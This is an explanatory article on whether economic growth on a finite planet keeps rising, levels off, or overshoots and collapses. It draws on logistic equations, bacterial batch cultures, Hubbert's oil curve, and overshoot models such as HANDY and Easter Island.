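# Economic growth on a finite planet: exponential growth, stagnation, or growth followed by decline

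## What would it mean for growth to be exponential, to level off, or to rise and fall?

Economic growth is an increase in the amount of goods and services that an economy produces. The world economy has grown by an average of a little over 2% a year since 1820, and scholars disagree about how long that can continue on a planet of fixed size. The best-known line in the dispute is a joke that only "a madman or an economist" could believe that exponential growth will continue forever in a finite world. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the quantity always takes the same time to double.

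The quotation is usually attributed to Kenneth Boulding, an American economist who gave evidence to the US Congress in 1973. O'Toole (2019), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, dated the earliest close matches to the autumn of that year and noted a partial match from Boulding twenty years earlier. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *How long can we sustain economic growth?*, instead credits the broadcaster David Attenborough, an attribution that the environmental activist George Monbiot has called incorrect. The wording also varies, which matters more to the argument. In a version that appears in a New Atlantis review of the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's book *Growth*, the folly is to expect indefinite growth "in anything physical". Someone could accept that version and still expect economic output to keep growing, provided that output is not a physical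 quantity.

The reviewer calls the slogan "little more than a tautology", since endless growth and a finite planet contradict each other by definition. Economic growth will certainly end when the Sun expands and engulfs the Earth in about five billion years, but knowing this does not help us predict when growth will end or what path it will take before then. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, published in American Scientist, reports a similar complaint from critics of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book built on a computer model of the world. They objected that nobody needs an elaborate model to show that exponential growth cannot last for ever.

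At 3% a year, a quantity grows tenfold in about 77 years. If the ceiling on that quantity turned out to be ten times higher than everyone had thought, growth could therefore continue for about 77 more years. A thousand years of such growth would multiply the quantity about ten trillion times, so exponential growth in anything physical will end long before the Sun does. Whether that applies to the economy depends on what is growing.

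### Output, materials, people and welfare

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Statisticians add up the value each producer adds, which is its sales minus the cost of inputs from other producers. A bakery that buys ingredients for $1 and sells the bread for $3 contributes $2. "Real" GDP is GDP corrected for inflation. If uncorrected GDP rises by 5% in a year and prices rise by 2%, real GDP grows by about 3%.

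Growth looks much faster without a correction for inflation. The forum post *Can an economy keep on growing?* reports that the world economy has grown about 7.5% a year since 1960, to 80 times its size then. The post labels its starting figure as inflation-adjusted, but the growth rate and the 80-fold increase both appear to use current prices, and so count six decades of inflation as growth.

GDP measures the value of goods and services, not the amount of material in them. A piano lesson and a sack of cement that sell to households at the same price add the same amount to GDP. Smith's reply to the slogan builds on this, arguing that growth often means using fewer resources than before, as when a firm finds a way to make a more valuable product from less material. GDP accounting allows for this, but it cannot show that economies have done it on any large scale. GDP also includes no deduction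 for the depletion of natural resources, as Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) notes in its definition. A country that pumps its last oil field dry counts the sales as output but records no loss for the empty field. Real GDP can therefore rise while the means of sustaining it shrink.

Throughput is the physical flow of energy and materials through an economy, from extraction to waste, and it is the quantity that a finite planet most clearly limits. The third and fourth quantities are population and welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. These need not move together. A commenter on the forum post shows how GDP and welfare can diverge, using the example of two neighbors who do each other's chores. Each pays the other $100 for a job that would have taken $120 worth of the payer's own time but takes only $80 worth of the other's. GDP rises by $200, but the neighbors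 are better off by only $80 in total, and they would have gained as much by swapping chores without payment. Industrialization moved a great deal of household work into the market, so some recorded GDP growth overstates the gain in welfare in this way.

Population and GDP diverged more sharply. *The World Economy*, the OECD Development Centre's summary of estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, reports that world population grew fourfold between 1000 and 1820, while income per person rose by only about half. Most of the extra output went to feeding extra people. Even supporters of limits distinguish between kinds of growth. *Tomorrow a call for limited growth*, a 1974 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, applies the limits to material growth and says that growth in knowledge, music and theater needs few natural resources. The reviewer of Smil expects population to peak late this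 century or early in the next, and the use of most important resources to peak toward the end of this century, while output may keep rising. A prediction that "growth will end" therefore needs to specify what will stop growing.

### Three paths in equations

Let Y be any one of these quantities and t the time in years. Under exponential growth the yearly increase is proportional to what already exists:

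dY/dt = rY

Here r is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. With r = 0.03, Y doubles every 23 years and is about twenty times its starting size after a century. Thomas Robert Malthus made this kind of growth famous in 1798. He argued that population, if nothing checked it, would double every 25 years, while harvests could at best grow by a fixed amount each period, so hunger, disease or delayed marriage would have to hold the population down. *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (Nautilus, 2015) reports that this reasoning implied 112 million people in Great Britain after a century. The actual population in 1900 was about 35 million, and most people were well fed.

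In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst wrote the check on growth into the equation:

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y/K)

The new term K is the carrying capacity, the largest population or level of activity that an environment can support indefinitely. The solution is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path that rises almost exponentially at first and levels off at K. With r = 0.03 and K = 100, Y grows at 2.97% a year when it is 1, at 1.5% when it is 50 and at 0.3% when it is 90. For GDP, the upper end of the curve would mean stagnation, a long period in which output stays level or nearly so.

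A ceiling of this kind fits an economy that depends on a flow resource, such as wind, which arrives at a limited rate but does not run out on human timescales. The economy can use only so much each year, but using it today leaves no less for tomorrow. Coal and oil are stock resources, which exist in a fixed quantity. They store energy from sunlight that took millions of years to accumulate, and once people use them up, there is no more to use.

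Even a stock does not always produce a decline. Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana, in *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models*, begin with a population that consumes a fixed amount of a resource for each new member. If growth per head is proportional to the amount of resource left, the outcome is again a logistic curve. Numbers rise until the resource is gone and then stay where they are, because existing members need nothing more. Decline enters once upkeep also draws on the stock, as it does for bacteria in a flask of sugar solution. A minimal version has two equations, in which S is the share of the stock that remains:

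dS/dt = −kSY

dY/dt = (gS − m)Y

The first equation describes depletion. In the second equation, g is the growth rate that a full stock makes possible, and m is the rate at which activity would shrink with no resource at all, as machines wear out or people die. If g = 0.05, m = 0.02 and k = 0.001, growth starts at 3% a year, and the stock would last a thousand years at the initial rate of use. Y peaks after about 138 years at nearly 13 times its starting level, with 40% of the stock still in the ground, and then falls toward zero. The model allows no recycling and no substitute for the resource, so an economy with either would follow a different path.

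| Year | Exponential | Logistic, K = 100 | Finite stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 150 | 90 | 48 | 12 |
| 200 | 403 | 80 | 9 |
| 250 | 1,808 | 95 | 5 |

### Why past growth does not reveal the path

After 25 years the three columns differ by about 2%. After 50 years the logistic path is only 3% below the exponential one, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth per year, which ordinary recessions would hide. These two paths stay close because the factor (1 − Y/K) is close to 1 while Y is far below K, which makes the logistic equation nearly the same as the exponential one.

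*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examines how well early data can predict where an S-curve will level off. Early data reveal much about the growth rate but almost nothing about the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the curve's midpoint. The paper constructs S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In a less extreme test, the researchers sampled five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. However, their method excluded ceilings above 2 in advance and assumed, correctly, that the curve was logistic. Nobody forecasting world output has either advantage.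 *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), which uses a different framework, also finds that estimates of the carrying capacity, or ceiling, have an extremely wide margin of error when they rely on the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

A close fit to the past doesn't help much either. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026), which compares exponential and logistic-type equations for counting cases in an epidemic, notes that parameters can remain uncertain even when the fitted curve matches the observations closely. Verhulst had this problem with Belgium. His logistic equation matched the country's past population figures and gave a maximum of 6.6 million people. A revised equation with a gentler slowdown also matched them, but gave a maximum of 9.4 million. By 2015 Belgium had 11 million people. In the 1920s the American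 biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve and found that it fit US census data from 1790 to 1910 remarkably well, with a limit of about 200 million. The country passed that limit in 1968. The world passed Pearl's limit for its population, 2 billion, in about 1930.

These failures don't prove that there is no ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the ceiling near twice the current level, wherever the true one lies, and they suggest reading such an estimate as a lower bound. Growth will therefore exceed many of these estimates whether or not there is a real ceiling higher up. Nautilus describes another explanation from the mathematician Joel Cohen, that forecasters had treated K as a constant, although people can raise it by irrigating land or inventing machines, and lower it by eroding soil. A moving ceiling is even harder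 to estimate. According to the review in The New Atlantis, Smil gives the example of oil, whose apparent peak in the 1970s turned out to be the top of one S-curve and the bottom of the next, after new drilling methods made more oil accessible.

### The long record of world output

Maddison's estimates go back to the first century. The early ones rest on scattered evidence and a good deal of conjecture, but the broad pattern is too large for their errors to erase. World output grew by about 0.01% a year in the first millennium and by 0.22% a year from 1000 to 1820, when it would have taken more than three centuries to double. From 1820 to 1998 it grew by 2.2% a year and doubled about every 32 years. Output rose sixfold in the eight centuries before 1820 and nearly fiftyfold in the 178 years after. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announces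 an update of the estimates, reports that GDP per person rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020.

World growth has slowed since 1973. Growth would slow on a logistic curve, but it would also slow in an economy with fewer births or a run of less useful inventions, so the slowdown by itself does not point to a physical ceiling. Growth is also still well above the average of the past two centuries. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported in October that the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% for 2026. At that rate, output would double in about 23 years.

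Two thousand years of data do not fit a single exponential curve either, because the growth rate rose from almost nothing to a few tenths of a percent and then to more than 2%. This suggests a fourth possible path, acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Some equations of this type reach infinity at a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted one to world population and jokingly gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow well before then.

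## What does the microbial growth curve show, and does it apply to economies?

Bacteria in a flask are the usual illustration of growth followed by decline. In this setup, called a batch culture, microbiologists put a few cells into a closed vessel of nutrient liquid, then add no food and remove no waste. The food is a finite stock, like the oil that an economy runs on.

### The phases of a batch culture

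Oregon State University's textbook *Microbial Growth* describes four phases of the microbial growth curve. In the lag phase, cells placed in new liquid hardly divide. They repair any damage and make enzymes and other molecules that the liquid does not supply. In the exponential (or log) phase, each cell splits in two at regular intervals, which can be as short as 20 minutes for *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. In the stationary phase, the number of living cells stays level because division has stopped or deaths cancel it out. The cells become smaller, their membranes let less through, and a protein binds to their DNA and protects it from damage. In the death phase, the number of living cells falls exponentially. Cells taken from this phase typically fail to grow even in fresh liquid.

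The French biologist Jacques Monod (1949), in *The Growth of Bacterial Cultures*, counted six phases, adding a phase of acceleration before exponential growth and a phase of retardation after it. He warned that "any one or several of these phases may be absent". The retardation phase is often too short to notice, and the stationary phase sometimes is too, so a culture can go from rapid growth to decline with almost no plateau.

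Monod listed three common reasons why growth ends: the cells exhaust a nutrient, poison themselves with their own waste, or change the acidity of the liquid. A culture can therefore stop growing with plenty of food left. *Survival guide* (Pletnev, Osterman and colleagues, 2015), a review of how *E. coli* endures starvation, attributes the later death phase to toxic products that build up while the population is level.

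### Food as a stock and food as a flow

A more realistic version of the earlier finite-stock model lets the growth rate level off when food is abundant:

dN/dt = m(S)N − δN

dS/dt = −m(S)N/Y

m(S) = m_max S/(K_s + S)

N is the mass of living cells per liter, S is the concentration of food, and δ is the death rate. Y here is the yield, the mass of new cells that a unit of food produces. The growth rate m(S) has an upper limit of m_max and is half of m_max when S equals K_s. Monod chose this formula because it was convenient and fitted his measurements, and he noted that other formulas would fit them too.

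For *E. coli* feeding on glucose, Monod's value of K_s is about 4 milligrams per liter. In a flask that starts with 100 milligrams per liter, the cells at first grow at 96% of their maximum rate. They still grow at 93% after eating half the food, and at 71% after eating nine-tenths of it. Growth stays close to exponential until the food is nearly gone, so a steady growth rate is poor evidence that plenty remains. This is also why the retardation phase can be so short.

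Suppose first that no cells die, so δ is zero. Each unit of food eaten becomes Y units of cells, so the sum N + YS never changes. The population therefore levels off at its starting size plus Y times the original amount of food. Shoemaker, Špacapan and Grilli (2025) show in *Microbial growth fundamentals* that this S-curve is the logistic curve when K_s is much larger than the initial concentration of food. When K_s is small, as it is for *E. coli* on glucose, the curve levels off more abruptly. In both cases, the ceiling depends on the original amount of food. Monod reports an experiment in which six times as much acetate, the limiting food, produced about six times as much bacterial growth.

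Once deaths are included, the sum N + YS falls at the rate δN. If the population settled at any level above zero, the sum would keep falling at a steady rate and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The population must therefore decline toward zero, however low the death rate is, and a little food may remain uneaten. The population peaks when food becomes so scarce that m(S) equals δ.

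With the same 100 milligrams of glucose, m_max = 1 per hour, Y = 0.5 and a death rate of 1% an hour, a small starting population peaks at about 49 milligrams per liter. Over the next few hours it shrinks so slowly that an observer might call it stable. Ten days after the peak, less than 5 milligrams per liter is left.

A chemostat is a culture vessel with an inlet and an outlet. Fresh liquid flows in at a constant rate, and an equal volume flows out with some of the cells and leftover food. If D is the share of the liquid replaced each hour and S_in is the concentration of food in the inflow, the equations become:

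dN/dt = m(S)N − (D + δ)N

dS/dt = D(S_in − S) − m(S)N/Y

The population now stays level when m(S) = D + δ, which means growth replaces the cells that die or wash out. With D = 0.2 and 100 milligrams of glucose per liter in the inflow, the same bacteria with the same death rate settle at about 47 milligrams per liter and stay there as long as the liquid flows. If D is too high for growth to keep up, all the cells wash out.

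The two vessels hold nearly the same mass of cells at their peaks, and for some hours both populations would look equally stable. The chemostat's population lasts because its food keeps arriving. A population or an economy that uses resources to maintain itself can hold a plateau only if it has a continuing supply of them, and it must decline if it lives on a fixed stock alone. That supply lasts only as long as its source, and even the chemostat's feed comes from a bottle that somebody has to refill.

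### Bartlett's bottle

In *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, a lecture he first gave in 1969 and repeated more than 1,700 times, the physicist Albert Bartlett described imaginary bacteria that double every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is half full at 11:59 and full at noon. Bartlett asked his audience how many of them would have noticed a problem by 11:55, when the bottle is only 3% full. If the bacteria then find three more empty bottles, they fill the second by 12:01, and the third and fourth by 12:02.

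The general rule is that multiplying the available space by F buys log₂F doubling times. Bartlett's *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the article on which he based the lecture, calls the bottle "mathematically identical" to exponentially growing use of fossil fuels. For a stock R, a current rate of use r₀ and a growth rate k, adding up the use in each future year gives the time until the stock is gone:

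T = (1/k) ln(1 + kR/r₀)

Bartlett's lecture puts world oil production in 1973 at 20 billion barrels and the remaining oil at 1,700 billion. At a constant rate of use, that oil would have lasted 85 years. If production had kept growing at its historical 7% a year, the oil would have lasted about 28 years. With the same growth, four times as much oil would have lasted about 46 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only while growth stays exponential, and oil production stopped growing exponentially almost at once. Bartlett told his audiences that this was because the oil-exporting countries had raised their prices. The bottle has no equivalent of that price rise, or of the slowdown in world population growth that he also reported, from 1.7% a year in 1986 to 1.3% in 1999.

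The story is also a poor picture of a real culture. Bacteria that doubled sixty times would number about a billion billion and fill roughly a cubic meter. Dense cultures of *E. coli* stop growing at around 5 billion cells per milliliter, when the cells take up about half a percent of the space, because food runs out or waste builds up. The story also ends at 12:02, before the bacteria either level off or die. It is an argument that exponential growth ends, but it gives no reason to expect a collapse rather than a plateau.

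### A second sugar, and life after the death phase

Monod gave *E. coli* a mixture of two sugars, glucose and sorbitol. The bacteria grew exponentially on the glucose, nearly stopped growing when it ran out, and then grew exponentially again on the sorbitol. He called this double cycle diauxie. Growth pauses because glucose prevents the cells from making the enzyme they need to digest the other sugar, so they have to make it after the glucose is gone. In some mixtures the population shrinks a little during the pause.

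Even bacteria can replace one exhausted resource with another. Someone who watched the culture only until the glucose ran out might have concluded, several hours too early, that growth had ended. But the second sugar, sorbitol, was in the flask from the start, so switching to it let the bacteria use the whole stock without making it any larger. When Monod changed the proportions of the mixture, growth in the first cycle rose and fell with the amount of glucose, and growth in the second with the amount of sorbitol.

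Some cells can survive the death phase. Ratib, Seidl and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution in Long-Term Stationary-Phase Batch Culture*, grew *E. coli* from a single strain and kept it for 1,200 days without adding food. The culture reached 5 billion living cells per milliliter on the first day. From day 10 to day 60 it held about 50 million per milliliter, and after that between 10,000 and a million. The survivors fed on the remains of dead cells, a food source that the simple batch model leaves out. They also evolved. The researchers sequenced 1,117 samples and found that new mutations had repeatedly spread through the two main lineages. Earlier work had shown that such mutants are often better at living on amino acids. *A Mutant RNA Polymerase Activates the General Stress Response* cites *E. coli* cultures that remained alive even longer, for at least 60 months.

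Recycling and adaptation prevented the extinction that the model predicts within weeks, but the long-term population was still at most one five-thousandth of the peak. An economy that shrank that much would have collapsed, even if what remained lasted for centuries.

Conditions in a laboratory flask are not typical of bacterial life. *E. coli* doubles about every 30 minutes in rich laboratory liquid, but *Genomewide Mutational Diversity in Escherichia coli Population Evolving in Prolonged Stationary Phase* cites an estimate that doubling may take as long as 40 hours on average in the gut. According to *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, most microbes spend most of their time not growing at all, with short periods of plentiful food between long periods of starvation. The growth curve shows what happens when a few cells get a large,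 one-time supply of food. People who apply it to the industrial economy think fossil fuels were such a supply.

### The case for the comparison

John Michael Greer, an American writer on ecology, defended the comparison in Resilience's *Civilization and succession* (2007) after readers objected that people are smarter than microbes. He replied that intelligence seems to make little difference to the pattern. Yeast and deer differ in intelligence much more than deer and humans do, yet both multiply and then die back when food, rather than predators, limits their numbers. He saw the same overshoot, or growth past a sustainable level, on Easter Island and among the lowland Maya, though archaeologists dispute both cases. As present-day evidence, he wrote that world oil production had peaked almost two years earlier, but production has since risen well above that level.

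Bardi and Lavacchi (2009), in *A Simple Interpretation of Hubbert's Model of Resource Exploitation*, tested the idea on particular industries. The American geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in the 1950s that US oil production would follow a bell-shaped curve, and it peaked in 1970, as he expected. Bardi and Lavacchi derived such a curve from two equations with the same form as those of the batch model in which cells die when food is scarce. Capital, such as ships, drilling rigs and workers, takes the place of the cells. It grows as companies reinvest part of their earnings and shrinks through wear and obsolescence. As the easy deposits run out, each ship or rig brings in less, until earnings no longer cover replacement. Production can therefore peak and fall with much of the resource still in the ground.

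Many models can produce a bell curve, so Bardi and Lavacchi required their equations to fit both production and capital, with capital peaking later. The equations fitted American whaling between 1807 and 1876 well, with barrels of whale oil as production and fleet tonnage as capital. They also fitted oil discoveries and exploratory wells in Norway and the United States, and gold mining in California and South Africa, though more roughly. There are few cases, mainly because records of capital are rare. In *Insights from the Lotka-Volterra Model* (2025), published by Economics from the Top Down, the researcher Blair Fix adds Alberta, Canada, where conventional oil and gas production peaked in 1998 and the number of active wells peaked soon after.

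These cases are all single industries in a wider economy. When American whaling declined, households lit their lamps with kerosene and the US economy kept growing. Bardi and Lavacchi's model leaves out prices and technology, and they recommend it for particular resources in stable markets, not for the world's whole supply. They add that capital from other industries can delay the peak and increase the amount extracted.

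US oil shows how leaving out technology can make the model's predictions wrong. Production fell for more than three decades after 1970, much as the model would predict, but horizontal wells and high-pressure fracturing of the rock then lifted it past its old peak. Fix represents this as a scientist adding food to the dish late in the experiment. Because the population is already large and hungry, the extra food produces a second peak that is higher but briefer than the first. That may turn out to describe US oil, but the model could not have predicted the new supply, and Fix says his own earlier forecast of a second peak was wrong.

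### Where people differ from bacteria

In the 2013 New York Times article *Overpopulation Is Not the Problem*, the environmental scientist Erle Ellis rejects the comparison: "We are nothing at all like bacteria in a petri dish." Ellis estimates that the Earth could have supported at most 100 million hunter-gatherers and perhaps three billion people on preindustrial farming, most of them poor. The population was 7.2 billion when he wrote. He concludes that human carrying capacity depends more on technology and social systems than on the environment. His work on Chinese agriculture had convinced him of the economist Ester Boserup's argument that growing populations find ways to get more from the same land.

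The physicist Tom Murphy replied in Do the Math's *The Already-Written Future?* that past success is no guarantee on a finite planet. He also pointed out that Ellis never mentions fossil fuels, although population rose most steeply when people were using them. Ellis is right that people can raise carrying capacity, as they did with agriculture long before coal. But the term covers only numbers that can last indefinitely. If billions of people eat because of fertilizer, pumps and tractors that depend on a shrinking stock of fuel, their number does not yet prove that carrying capacity has risen to match. It would prove this if flows such as sunlight and wind could run the same farms.

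People also respond to scarcity before a resource runs out. A bacterium at 11:58 grows as fast as it did at 11:00, but a mining company that expects a shortage can hold back some ore to sell later at a higher price. Higher prices lead buyers to use less and reward anyone who finds a substitute, but they do not always relieve a shortage quickly. Bardi and Lavacchi found that the price rises of the 1970s led US companies to drill many more exploratory wells, but discoveries did not rise to match. People may also fail to act on a shortage they foresee. Fix notes that a government could hold oil production constant with quotas, which would make the model useless, but thinks governments rarely do so.

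Birth rates are a clearer difference. Bacteria divide when they are well fed, but people in rich, well-fed countries have chosen to have smaller families. The slowdown in population growth that Bartlett reported came mostly from fewer births rather than hunger. A human population can stop growing while it still has food, which cannot happen in any version of the batch model.

The most important difference between bacteria and economies, for economic output, may be the yield, or the amount produced per unit of resource. In Monod's acetate experiment, each milligram of food produced between 0.35 and 0.37 milligrams of cells at every concentration, and he found that the yield hardly varied even between genetic variants of a strain. GDP has no such fixed yield, because it measures value, not material. If GDP per unit of a resource rises fast enough, output can grow while use of that resource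 falls. How far and for how long it can rise depends on technology and physics, and can't be inferred from bacterial growth.

Like microbes in a closed culture, an economy whose essential inputs come only from a finite stock cannot level off permanently without substitutes. If use keeps growing exponentially, new discoveries delay depletion by less than their size suggests. But the death phase is not a forecast of what will happen to the world economy, which has never depended on a finite stock alone. Its food has always been grown with sunlight, and sunlight and wind now also supply some of its electricity.

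A better model would be a flask that starts with a supply of sugar and also receives a slow drip of it. With the same bacteria as before, 100 milligrams of glucose per liter at the start and a drip of 0.2 milligrams an hour, the population would rise to about 50 milligrams per liter on the original sugar. It would then fall toward 10, the level at which the drip supports just enough growth to replace the cells that die, and would be halfway there after about three days. A drip of 1 milligram an hour would hold the population near 50. Unlike the bacteria, people can increase their steady supply of energy by building solar panels and wind turbines while they still have fossil fuel to build them with.

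## What decides whether growth levels off or overshoots and collapses?

A logistic curve levels off smoothly because growth slows without delay as Y approaches the ceiling K, and K stays the same whatever Y does. If either condition fails, an economy can grow past the level it can sustain. Whether it then settles back or collapses depends on how far it overshoots and how much damage it does while above that level.

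### Stocks, delays and damage

An economy that grows on a stock resource can overshoot, like the bacteria that used up a flask of sugar and then had only a slow drip to live on. It avoids collapse only if it builds up its flow resources or finds another stock in time.

Delay can cause overshoot even without a stock. Suppose growth responds to the value that Y had T years ago:

dY/dt = rY(1 − Y(t − T)/K)

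By a standard result, Y approaches K without passing it only if r times T is below about 0.37. Above that, Y overshoots K and swings back, and above about 1.57 the swings never die out. An economy growing at 3% a year would overshoot if its response to the ceiling lagged by more than 12 years, and would keep swinging indefinitely if the lag exceeded 52 years. At 6% a year, lags half as long would have the same effects. Lags of this length are plausible, because a government that decides to burn less coal may own power stations with decades left to run.

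A delay alone doesn't change the ceiling, K, so Y swings around it. Damage lowers K. For example, a herd that overgrazes a pasture can kill the roots and let the soil wash away, and the land then feeds fewer animals than before. World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, combines a stock, delays and damage in a large set of equations. Smaller models make it easier to see the effect of each.

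### When waste sets the limit

Gazeau (2026), in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, models an economy whose growth slows as its waste accumulates:

dW/dt = bN − e_max W/(K_W + W)

dN/dt = rN(1 − W/W_c)

N is the level of activity, W is the amount of harmful waste, and b is the waste that each unit of activity produces. Nature and treatment plants remove waste faster as it accumulates, but never faster than e_max. K_W is the amount of waste at which removal runs at half that maximum. Growth stops when waste reaches W_c, and activity shrinks if waste goes higher.

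Activity can stay level only when W = W_c and removal keeps up with production. Setting the first equation to zero at that point gives the level at which activity settles:

N* = W_c e_max / (b(K_W + W_c))

The absolute limit on processing is higher:

N_c = e_max / b

Above N_c, waste grows without end because even removal at full capacity cannot keep up. With Gazeau's numbers (b = 1, e_max = 10, K_W = 5 and W_c = 8), N* is about 6.2 and N_c is 10. If activity stays between the two, waste eventually stops accumulating, but at a harmful level. For example, if activity stayed at 8, waste would level off at 20, two and a half times the amount that stops growth.

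Gazeau proves that when growth responds immediately to waste, activity ends up at N* from any starting point above zero. Activity fluctuates on the way because waste takes time to build up. With r = 0.3 and a low starting point, it climbs to about 7.1, dips below 6.2 and then settles, without coming near 10.

Gazeau warns that delays may change this result. If growth responds to waste after a delay of more than about 1.4 time units, activity never settles at N*. With a delay of 3 time units, activity passes 10 while growth is still responding to the earlier, lower level of waste. It peaks at about 13, then falls by roughly 98% to about 0.2 before the waste clears and growth resumes.

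Outside forcing can also keep activity above N_c. For example, a government might subsidize a polluting industry, or the industry's waste might harm people who have no say over how much it produces. In either case, the waste doesn't slow the industry's growth.

In such cases it is useful to know the reserve time, which is how long it takes to reach a critical level. Gazeau holds activity at 12 and starts with 2 units of waste. Production exceeds maximum removal by 2 units per unit of time, and waste must rise by 6 units to reach W_c, so a simple estimate is 3 units of time. Waste actually reaches W_c in 0.85 units of time, because removal runs far below its maximum when there is little waste to remove. Dividing the remaining room by the excess can therefore overestimate the reserve time by a factor of more than three.

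Resources have reserve times too. If use exceeds regrowth, the reserve time is roughly the amount above the critical level divided by the difference between use and regrowth. The shortest reserve time sets the limit, whether it belongs to a resource or to waste. A country with enough coal for centuries might reach the limit on its smoke within decades. In other cases a resource runs out first. A person can survive for weeks without food, and untreated kidney failure, which lets waste build up in the blood, can kill within days to weeks, but lack of oxygen kills much faster than either.

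Recycling raises the waste limits but does not remove them. If people recover 40% of the waste stream, N* rises from 6.2 to 10.3 and N_c from 10 to 16.7. At 3% growth, an economy would use up that gain in 17 years. Waste can also lower the limits by damaging whatever renews resources or removes waste. Gazeau gives the example of diclofenac, a veterinary drug that poisoned vultures feeding on dead livestock in South Asia and cut the populations of several species by more than 95%. Antibiotics in wastewater can kill the microbes that break waste down, which lowers e_max.

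Gazeau did not fit the equations to data, and calls the numerical example "pedagogical, not predictive". They leave out trade, substitution and new technology.

### A forest that grows back slowly

In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor published a model of Easter Island in which people live off a renewable resource that nobody owns. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, describe it as a Malthusian model with only two variables, population N and resource R. In its basic form it is a predator-prey model:

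dR/dt = sR(1 − R/R_max) − hRN

dN/dt = N(chR − m)

The resource regrows along a logistic curve at a rate of up to s, and people harvest it at a rate that depends on the population's size and how much of the resource is left. Each person harvests hR, which raises population growth by chR. Without harvest, the population would shrink at the rate m.

These equations can produce overshoot even though they contain no finite stock, lasting damage or explicit delay. The resource starts out full, so people can at first draw it down much faster than it regrows, as if it were a finite stock. Suppose a forest regrows by at most 4% a decade, and the population grows by 10% a decade when the forest is full, stays level when it is half full and shrinks by 10% a decade when it is gone. A small group of settlers would grow to about 2.3 times the population the forest could support permanently, then decline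 for centuries. If the forest regrew ten times faster, the population would barely overshoot.

Brander and Taylor argued that Easter Island's palms grew unusually slowly, which would explain why most other Polynesian islands escaped its supposed fate. When people use a forest, a fishery, groundwater or any other renewable resource faster than it renews, they deplete the stock.

### HANDY and its two routes to collapse

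In 2014 Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay added inequality and stored wealth to a model of this kind and called the result HANDY, for Human and Nature Dynamics. Commoners harvest nature and add what they produce to a shared store of wealth. Elites produce nothing, but each consumes κ times as much as a commoner. When the store runs low, everyone's consumption falls in proportion, and hunger raises the death rate from 1% a year toward 7%. Elites start with more, so they go hungry later than commoners.

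In a master's thesis, *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model*, Sendera (2019) reran the main cases. In a society without elites, the result depended on the harvest rate. At the lowest of three rates, population rose to a plateau. At two and a half times that rate, it swung up and down before settling. At five and a half times the lowest rate, people used up almost all of nature and the society collapsed permanently.

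Inequality is the other cause of collapse. Sendera returned to the lowest harvest rate and added a tiny elite whose members consumed ten times as much as commoners. The elite grew and used up so much of the stored wealth that the commoners starved. With no workers left to produce anything, the elite died out too. This kind of collapse comes from a shortage of labor, so an observer who looked only at the condition of forests and soils could miss the danger. Nature can recover afterwards because nobody is left to harvest it.

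An unequal society can avoid collapse in HANDY. When Sendera raised the commoners' birth rate to 6.5% a year and lowered the elites' to 2%, a society with the same tenfold gap in consumption reached a lasting balance. Badoual and colleagues report that later researchers sometimes prevented collapse by letting some elites become commoners.

The result still depends on harsh assumptions about society. Sendera doubts that HANDY reflects reality as well as its creators suggest, noting that it has no middle class and that elites neither invest nor cut back to avert a collapse. HANDY also keeps birth rates fixed, at 3% a year in the standard case. People in the model cannot choose to have smaller families, so population can stop growing only when hunger raises the death rate to match the birth rate.

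### Adding a resource that runs out

Badoual and colleagues removed the division between elites and commoners and added a non-renewable stock. People now harvest nature and also extract the stock, and both feed a common reserve. Population grows when the reserve per person is high and shrinks when it is low. Since the stock eventually runs out or becomes irrelevant, a lasting population has to live on renewable resources alone, which requires:

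B* < h < B* + C

B* is the amount each person consumes when births and deaths balance. The harvest coefficient h is the most one person can harvest when nature is plentiful. C measures nature's capacity and also sets how fast nature regrows. If h is below B*, people cannot support themselves from renewable resources, no matter how few they are. If h is above B* + C, they harvest nature faster than it can regrow.

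Between these limits, the size of the lasting population is (B* + C − h)(h − B*)/B*. If B* and C both equal 1, the population is largest, at 0.25 in the model's units, when h is 1.5. Raising h to 1.9 reduces it to 0.09, so more effective harvesting can support fewer people.

The table gives some of the simulations by Badoual and colleagues, all with C = 1.

| Harvest coefficient h | Consumption B* | Initial stock | Condition met? | Outcome |
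|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 | No | Collapse |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 3 | No | Higher peak and later collapse |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | Yes | Lasting population |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 1 | Yes | Reserve runs out for a time, then lasting population |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 | Yes | Collapse |

With three times the stock, a society that consumed more than it could harvest from nature supported more people for longer but still collapsed. A much larger stock could make the population look stable for a long time.

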